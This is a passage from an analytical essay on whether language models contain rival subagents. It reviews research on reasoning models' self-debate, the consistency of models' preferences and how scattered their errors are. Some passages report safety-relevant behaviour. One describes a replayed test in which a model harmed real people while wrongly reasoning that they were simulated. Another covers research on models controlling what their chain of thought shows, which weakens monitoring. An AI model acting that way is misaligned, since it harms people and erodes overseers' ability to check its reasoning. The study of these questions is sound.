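Merging is easiest when the parts have the same evidence and trust it equally, since they can then agree on fixed weights and no part has to lose a bet. Parts of a single mind are often better placed for this than Critch's rival states, because a connection between them can carry everything one part has learned. Merging is also easier if a designer or training process can read each part's aims directly and remove its power to block decisions. The parts then can't exaggerate their aims, and a part that loses out can't abandon the deal. It also helps if the parts can foresee the choices they will face, because they can then tell whether the weights are acceptable.

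Bargaining is likely to last when parts hold information that others can't check, as some brain systems do, or when each controls something the others need. It also suits a mind that keeps facing new kinds of choices. Weights the parts agreed on for one set of options may work out badly for some of them when the options change, but a procedure such as "I cut, you choose" still applies to options they didn't foresee.

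Greater capability could make a mind's parts more likely to merge or less. A more capable system can compare evidence, plan for more possibilities and rewrite itself, all of which help it to merge. But if its parts learn separately, they may also get better at exaggerating their needs and getting around agreements. Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will become consistent is therefore most plausible for a system where one process already controls how the rest are rewritten. If several parts can each rewrite themselves but not one another, a merger would need the consent of all of them, and any part that expected to lose would have a reason to refuse. The prediction can be tested by measuring how consistent trained AI models are.

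## Reasoning models that argue with themselves

Some AI models appear to argue with themselves before they answer. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before giving an answer. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The chain of thought often contains remarks such as "Wait, that can't be right" or "Another idea".

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that these models reason better because, as they work through a problem, they simulate a debate between people with different personalities and expertise. The idea recalls Minsky's *The Society of Mind*. If they are right, training that rewards correct answers has produced something like a mind with conflicting parts, although nobody designed it that way.

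### How the study scored the reasoning

The study compares two reasoning models from 2025 with ordinary models from the same families, which developers had trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. One pair is DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the other is QwQ-32B and Qwen-2.5-32B. Each model wrote out its working for the same 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and following instructions. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then counted four behaviours:

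- Question and answer: the text asks something and later answers it.
- Perspective shift: it moves to a different idea, assumption or approach.
- Conflict of perspectives: it expresses disagreement or makes a correction, as in "No, actually...".
- Reconciliation: it combines conflicting views.

On a sample of texts, Gemini's counts agreed fairly well with a human's. Agreement scores ranged from 0.63 for questions to 0.86 for conflict, where 1 is perfect agreement.

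Longer working has more room for all four behaviours, so Kim and colleagues compared the models problem by problem and adjusted for length. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the reasoning model's working contained each behaviour at least twice.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | +34.5 | +45.9 |
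| Perspective shift | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict of perspectives | +1.2 (not statistically significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciliation | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Open conflict therefore rose clearly in only one of the two pairs. Before the adjustment, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.2 conflicts per problem and DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.5, but DeepSeek-R1 also wrote much more. Gemini counted about 58 suggestions, opinions and pieces of information in DeepSeek-R1's average text, compared with 15 in DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek-R1 therefore had 5.5 conflicts per hundred such statements, and DeepSeek-V3 had 10. The rates for QwQ and Qwen were 8.6 and 7.9. By this cruder measure, the reasoning models produce more conflict mainly because they write more.

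According to the abstract, conversational behaviour accounts for the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy. In the study's statistical model, it accounts for only a little more than 20 per cent of that advantage. Each extra conflict is associated with a 0.6-point fall in accuracy, and each expression of agreement or satisfaction with a 2-point rise. This doesn't show that conflict does harm, because a reasoning model will correct itself more often when it is stuck and is more likely to express agreement when it has just found the answer.

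### Adding surprise

Experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. Kim and colleagues applied a sparse autoencoder to a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1. This tool breaks a network's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to respond to a particular kind of text. They picked a feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!", mostly in conversations, and strengthened or weakened it while the model worked, a technique called steering.

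The model was playing Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model normally solved 27.1 per cent of 1,024 puzzles. Strengthening the feature raised this to 54.8 per cent, and weakening it lowered it to 23.8 per cent. Strengthening the feature also increased all four conversational behaviours and added nearly six checks of the result per puzzle.

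The experiment shows that the feature affects accuracy, but whether conversation explains the improvement is less clear. When the researchers steered other, randomly chosen features, conversational ones raised accuracy by only about 4 points more than non-conversational ones. Most of the 28-point gain seems to come from surprise, which may simply prompt the model to look again. Steering may also help by making the model write more. In one example, the steered model tries many combinations before it finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77) = 75. Without steering, it stops after a few lines and gives an answer using numbers that weren't in the puzzle.

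Steering towards surprise also activated a wider range of features that another AI model had labelled as related to personality or expertise. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of more diverse perspectives inside the network. But the labels are loose. Nearly half of all the features counted as expertise, and one "personality" feature responds to words about gambling and casinos.

### Rewarding only correct answers

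To find out whether debate appears without encouragement, the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model with no training in following instructions, to play Countdown. Nine tenths of the reward depended on a correct answer and one tenth on the layout. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 per cent. Questions and conflicts became more common, although nothing rewarded them directly, while reconciliation hardly increased. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160, then declined as the model needed fewer of them to reach an answer.

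Rewarding a model for accuracy can therefore make its reasoning more conversational. The model had already learned to predict human writing, which is full of questions and disagreements, so training could strengthen whichever of these existing habits led to correct answers.

A sample from step 120 shows what the scoring counts as debate. The model had to make 14 from 3, 44, 56 and 66. After each of its first four attempts, it noted that the result was not 14. Gemini counted these notes as four checks and also as four conflicts of perspective. It identified two personas in the text, a diligent calculator and an evaluator who considers whether the puzzle is solvable. After eight attempts, the model concluded that the puzzle might be impossible, although 44 − 3 × (66 − 56) = 14 is a solution.

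The eight attempts contain only four different sums. Three of the attempts come to 37 when worked out correctly, and another three come to 163, because the model kept rearranging the same additions and subtractions. The supposed evaluator commented on the failures but not on the repetition, which a real second person would probably have noticed.

### Dialogue compared with monologue

In another experiment, the researchers first trained small models to imitate examples of reasoning, then rewarded them for correct answers as before. Some models imitated dialogues between two, three or four characters with different personalities. Others imitated monologues that solved the same problems correctly.

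| Model and stage of reward training | Accuracy after dialogues | Accuracy after monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, step 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, step 150 | 40% | 18% |

The models that started with dialogues clearly learned faster, but it is uncertain whether they also ended up more accurate. According to the main text, their final accuracy was higher, whereas according to the caption to the learning curves, the two groups eventually converged. Even the Qwen model that had imitated no examples caught up in the end. Similarly, the simulated animals' separate learners had their clearest advantage early in training.

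The dialogues and monologues differ in more than the number of speakers. In one of the printed dialogues, the first character wrongly rejects the pair 2 and 7, and the second points out the mistake. The matching monologue accepts the pair straight away. A model therefore gets practice in correcting errors from the dialogue but not from the monologue. The study has no condition in which a single speaker makes the same mistake and corrects it, so it can't separate the benefit of several voices from the benefit of seeing corrections.

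Practice with Countdown dialogues also helped models learn to judge whether political claims were true. But this test compared those models only with ones that hadn't imitated any examples, so monologues might have helped just as much.

### Several voices or one careful one

Kim and colleagues tested whether Gemini can tell speakers apart by giving it transcripts of 1,196 public debates with the names removed. Its estimates of the number of speakers followed the true numbers closely. It assigned 82 per cent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69 per cent when there were four. Because every debate had at least two participants, the test could not measure how often Gemini finds several voices in one person's writing.

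Its instructions make that mistake likely. They list words such as "wait" and "but", and moves from calculation to checking or correction, as possible signs of a new perspective. Someone who adds up a bill and then checks the total could count as two people. Gemini also filled in a personality questionnaire for each voice, and one item asks whether the person tends to find fault with others. A passage of error-checking will naturally score as disagreeable. The greater range of personalities in the reasoning models' working may therefore partly reflect how much they check.

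Checking can improve accuracy without a second point of view. Suppose a model's first answer is right 60 per cent of the time, and its check accepts every correct answer and detects 80 per cent of wrong ones. After each detected mistake, the model makes one fresh attempt, which also has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Its accuracy rises to 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 79 per cent. If the check accepted or rejected answers at random, accuracy would stay at 60 per cent. The method suits Countdown particularly well because checking a sum is much easier than finding one.

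If reasoning models work by simulating different people, we might expect them to do well on tests of understanding what people know and believe. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compares nine models on three such tests and finds that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 generally did no better than non-reasoning models such as DeepSeek-V3. This is only indirect evidence against the idea, because a model could argue usefully with itself about arithmetic without understanding people well.

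Kim and colleagues don't take sides on whether the text is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. Their results support the more modest claim that training for correct answers favours text in which a model questions and corrects itself.

### One reward for every voice

Even if the voices are distinct, they conflict only in their verdicts. The reward depends on the final answer, so a voice gains nothing when its proposal prevails, just as the letter demons in Pandemonium gained nothing by winning. One set of weights produces all the voices, and each can draw on everything the others have written. They therefore lack private information and separate rewards, which were the main sources of lasting conflict between the planner and the doer.

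Two of the study's researchers, Evans and Agüera y Arcas, draw a bolder conclusion in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), written with the philosopher Benjamin Bratton. They write that "Conflict is not a bug but a resource", and that the conversational structure causally accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems, a stronger claim than a share of a little over 20 per cent supports. They also recommend building in features such as devil's advocates instead of leaving them to emerge. If a designer gave each advocate its own reward, the advocates would have conflicting aims, not just conflicting verdicts, and the designer would face the same exaggeration and concealment that occur with human advocates. Evans and colleagues leave open which findings are true of reasoning in general and which are specific to how developers train these models.

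### Reasoning that no longer needs writing

A written argument may also come after the decision it seems to produce. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examines how four open models decide whether to comply with a request or refuse it. The decision was nearly settled once a model had written the first fifth of its reasoning, and most of the remaining text had little effect on it. Reasoning also did not make any of the models consistently better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three became too willing to comply, and the fourth became more inclined to refuse. A model may be able to make these judgements without working through steps. In Countdown, it often has to try several sums before it finds one that works, so the written steps are more likely to affect the answer.

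Newer models depend less on written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written chain of thought when the base model, the network before it is trained to reason, has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so it falls as models improve. Some changes to a network's architecture also improve reasoning without a written chain of thought. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better prediction reliably increases how much work a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

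OpenAI also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. A future model might therefore solve a hard problem with no visible argument, or write an argument that has little to do with how it reached the answer. It could still generate and reject candidate answers internally, which counting words such as "wait" would not detect. Researchers would have to look for competing answers in the network's internal activity and test whether changing them changes the result.

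## How consistent trained language models are

The voices in a reasoning model's chain of thought disagree within a single answer. Omohundro's prediction that capable systems will become consistent is about choices made on many separate occasions. Since 2025, several research groups have tested language models for this kind of consistency by giving them thousands of separate choices and looking for contradictions.

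### One utility function for 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of short statements, such as "You receive a kayak," from a list of 500. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers A and B. Each model compared each pair 20 times, ten in each order, because the order can affect the answer.

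The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has a bell curve of utilities with its own average and variance, and every comparison uses a fresh draw from both outcomes' curves. Suppose a horse, a kayak and a mug have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model will pick the horse over the kayak 84 per cent of the time, the kayak over the mug equally often, and the horse over the mug 98 per cent of the time. If it answers once for each pair, its three answers will form a cycle about 4 per cent of the time, even though the average utilities give a single ranking. Taking the majority of 20 answers for each pair would remove nearly all these cycles.

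Mazeika and colleagues measured the fit by checking whether the utilities predicted a model's usual choice on pairs set aside for testing. The predictions were right 92.0 per cent of the time for GPT-4o, one of the most capable models in the study, and 50.3 per cent of the time for a program that answered at random. The fit was better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), and cycles fell below 1 per cent of triples in the largest models. More capable models also valued gambles more like an expected-utility maximiser would.

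The forced choice limits what these results show about completeness. David and John's pizza committee would have to answer A or B about anchovy and mushroom, although it ranks neither above the other. A model that always picks the first option will choose each outcome ten times out of 20, which looks the same as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues treat greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model could become more decisive only because it has learned to answer questions of this form.

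It is also unclear how far the fitted utilities guide behaviour. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option only a little more than 60 per cent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted rankings to seven newer models and predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices they had set aside for testing. They found no reliable effect when they used the models' preferences as incentives for better work, according to a summary by other researchers. A ranking can therefore predict answers to hypothetical questions well without acting as a goal in other tasks.

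### Ladders of better and worse outcomes

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function fitted to a fixed list of choices may not extend to new ones. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and made each the middle step of a seven-step ladder. The steps vary the quality or intensity of an outcome but not its quantity, so the test doesn't measure whether a model prefers saving more lives to saving fewer. One ladder ranges from ten minutes of faint contentment to ten minutes of the greatest happiness of a person's life.

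Each model also compared every step with 30 fixed statements from outside the ladder, such as an alligator being saved from death, again 20 times per pair. As the happiness increases, a model with consistent values should never become less likely to choose it over saving the alligator. The slides for *Incoherent Values?* show that GLM-4.5 Hybrid became less likely to choose happiness at two of the six steps up. If such a fall reverses the choice, it creates a cycle in which the model prefers step 4 to step 3, step 3 to saving the alligator, and saving the alligator to step 4.

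With 100 ladders and 30 statements, each model produced 3,000 of these seven-point curves. On average, 59.5 per cent of the curves never fell. The table gives the percentages for the six models that the researchers tested with reasoning both off and on.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
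| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The lowest score, 10.1 per cent, came from GLM-4.5 Base, a model not yet trained to act as an assistant. The models did much better when they compared two steps of the same ladder, choosing the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that Mazeika and colleagues overstated how coherent models are, and that consistency does not simply grow with capability. GPT-5.4 Mini scored higher than the larger GPT-5.4, whether reasoning was off or on. Llama 3.1 8B, a much less capable model, scored 60.0 per cent, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning seemed to matter more than size, though it lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

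The two studies' results are more compatible than they look. A curve fails if it falls at any of six steps. If each step independently had a 92 per cent chance of not falling, about 61 per cent of curves would pass (0.92 to the sixth power). The ladders also mostly test small differences, where even a good utility function is most likely to be wrong. So a ranking can predict most of a model's choices even if those choices are inconsistent often enough to fail a strict test.

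The scores also don't reliably show which models are most consistent. A model that always chose the alligator would pass, because its curve would be flat and never fall. Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on, but only 58 per cent of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest proportion of any model. Some of its apparent consistency may come from not responding to the difference between steps.

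The researchers scored GLM-4.5 Base by the exact probabilities it gave to A and B, so even a tiny dip counts as a fall. The other models' scores come from 20 answers, which can easily produce ties. This difference weakens the evidence from GLM-4.5 Base's low score, which the slides treat as strong support for the view that an untrained base model mixes many personas and that later training selects among them.

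Models were less consistent about religion and personal freedom than about the lives of people and animals. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce real disagreements in their training text. But only one of the 100 ladders concerns religion and only three concern personal freedom, so the pattern could come from the wording of a few statements.

### Choosing by position

A language model may have nothing at stake when it answers a hypothetical question, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on the task they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and then had to answer it. More capable models tended to produce fewer preference cycles (the correlation was −0.67). This supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding with a different kind of choice.

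Some of the cycles came from models that tended to pick an option because of its position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the six most biased models, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a rank-based version was no longer statistically significant. On workplace tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that models largely satisfied the tested axioms of utility theory, but that position also influenced their choices between nearly identical options.

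Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all models included, because a cycle is incoherent whatever its cause. That is reasonable for judging whether a model is reliable. But the exclusions matter a great deal for the question of conflicting aims, because a habit of choosing option A has nothing to do with wanting what option A describes.

The results also depend on the kind of decision. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues asked models for both probabilities and decisions, then worked out which preferences would best explain them. Wang and colleagues summarise that study's finding as only moderate coherence.

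### Several rankings in one model

Some contradictions are too regular to be random noise around one ranking. Suppose a model followed the ranking of each of the three parts in the earlier road trip example a third of the time. It would choose Memphis over New York, New York over Chicago, and Chicago over Memphis, each two thirds of the time. A model with a single ranking and equal noise on every option that made the first two choices at those rates would choose Memphis over Chicago at least two thirds of the time.

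In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for contradictory preferences in seven models. They used four sets of 50 items and asked which of two jokes was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life and whom a runaway car should hit. In the car dilemmas, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Significant contradictions remained in every model and task when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

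Their test assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. Mazeika and colleagues' utility function lets the noise vary between items, which can produce some milder violations of the test. Varying noise can't explain a cycle in the majority answers, as in the athlete example, because the outcome with the higher average utility is always chosen more than half the time.

Chawla and colleagues then described each model's answers as a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own share of the answers. In most cases the mixture predicted new pairs at least as well as a single ranking. Gemma 4 31B's answers needed only one ranking for the car dilemmas, in which it protected children and pregnant women, but the equivalent of about three for the jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers needed nearly five for the dilemmas. Human answers needed between two and three.

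A ranking need not represent a goal, even though these rankings resemble the members of an imaginary committee and the researchers call the model a "parliament of thoughts". In the results for city populations, two rankings that account for about two fifths of DeepSeek-R1 14B's answers put Denver third among the 50 cities, while its most common ranking put it 41st. The model has nothing to gain from Denver being large, and these rankings reflect consistent confusion about the city's population.

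Chawla and colleagues interpret the mixtures as confusion when the question is factual and as plural values when it is moral. Both cases have the same kind of statistical evidence, so the interpretation depends on the subject of the question. They acknowledge that errors correlated across items could look like several rankings, and they make no claim about mechanisms inside the models.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

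Unlike preferences, many tasks have correct answers. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses such tasks to test whether models fail by making the same mistake repeatedly or by making different mistakes each time. It splits a model's error into bias, which is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance, which measures how much its answers scatter around their average. For numerical answers, the average squared error equals the bias squared plus the variance.

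Suppose the right answer to a question is 10 and three models each answer it four times.

| Answers | Average | Bias squared | Variance | Share of error due to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 0% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 8, 16, 8, 16 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues call the share in the last column error-incoherence. For multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, they used a version suited to probabilities. They also measured error-incoherence on programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

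Errors were less consistent on questions that took the models longer to answer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared long and short answers to the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer answers, although their accuracy was about the same. But a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered that share in every model except Sonnet 4. Length may therefore be partly a symptom of inconsistency, because a model keeps writing when its reasoning goes wrong on a particular attempt.

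The researchers compared Qwen3 models of different sizes, up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The larger models still made fewer errors overall. For example, if squared bias falls from 10 to 2 and variance falls from 10 to 8, the total error halves while the share due to variance rises from 50 to 80 per cent. In a separate experiment, networks trained to imitate a program that minimises a mathematical function showed the same imbalance, with bias falling much faster than variance as the networks got larger.

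Averaging a model's answers helps because scattered errors cancel out. If the third model in the table gives the average of four independent answers, its variance falls from 16 to 4 while its bias stays the same, so the share of its error due to variance falls from 80 to 50 per cent. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini by collecting 320 answers to each science question and averaging groups of up to 32. They point out that averaging is often impractical for a system acting in the world, because it can't undo an action and try again.

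They expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measurements support this for tasks where the training objective matches what people want. They acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers train a capable system on the wrong objective. Such a system could make the same harmful choice every time.

### Judgements that don't match actions

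A model's actions can also conflict with its answers to questions about those actions. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed a test in which an Anthropic model had acted against people outside the test. The model often took the harmful action even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that this would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

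Other studies have found milder evidence of the same gap. In Mazeika and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others, although it may deny this when asked. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they choose.

A difference in context could explain this gap without a second part of the model that has different aims, even though the gap clearly resembles human hypocrisy. A direct question draws attention to harm, while a long task fills the model's input with instructions and partial results. In the replays, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. One network could judge the same people to be real in one context and simulated in the other. That inconsistency would be dangerous, but it would not be evidence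 of rival aims. Context would be a weaker explanation if a model stated a judgement and acted against it at the same point in a task.

### Inconsistency without conflict

A mind with no conflicting parts can still behave inconsistently. The answers 6, 14, 6 and 14 might come from two parts that take turns, one that gives low numbers and one that gives high ones, or from a single process that sometimes makes an arithmetic mistake. Random sampling of words, the order of the options and the surrounding text can all make a single network give contradictory answers.

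Conflict can also exist without inconsistency. The scavenger's two detectors have opposed aims, but its choices would show no cycles or variance. When an arbitration rule is effective, behaviour alone does not reveal the conflict.

Fewer cycles in more capable models could therefore mean that their parts have merged, that arbitration between them has improved, or that there were never any rival parts and the models have become less noisy. The measurements partly support Omohundro's prediction about consistent behaviour, but they can't show whether a capable model has one set of aims.

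### Looking for rival parts inside a model

Better evidence would come from finding separate mechanisms that push towards different goals and altering them one at a time. Studies of rats with brain damage provided this kind of evidence about habit and planning.

Suppose a model protects children in 70 per cent of car dilemmas and high-status adults in the other 30 per cent. If switching off one mechanism made it always protect children, and switching off another made it always protect high-status adults, the two mechanisms would be plausible rivals. If switching off either one only made the answers more random, the evidence for rivals would be weak. To judge whether plausible rivals were subagents, researchers would then have to test them in unfamiliar situations. A mechanism that found new ways to protect children would be more likely to be a subagent than one that only responded to the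 word "child".

Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas, called linear probes, to predict an outcome's utility from a language model's internal activity. The probes did little better than chance on a model with about 1 billion parameters, but on larger models they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. This is evidence that large models represent something like utility internally. But the probes were trained to predict one utility per outcome, not several competing ones, and reading a signal from a model's activity doesn't establish that the signal causes its choices.

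The same researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer like a simulated assembly of citizens, which raised its agreement with the assembly from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Training can therefore reshape a model's preferences, but this training adjusted the model's answers as a whole and did not isolate a part responsible for any one goal.

Personas are better candidates for subagents than single habits are, because their effects are broader. Ajayi and colleagues cite work from 2025 and 2026 in which the characters a model can adopt correspond to stable internal representations that affect many aspects of its behaviour. But a model's ability to adopt different personas doesn't show that they conflict within it. To show that, researchers would need to find two personas active during the same decision and favouring different answers, then show that weakening either one leads the model to give the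 other's answer.
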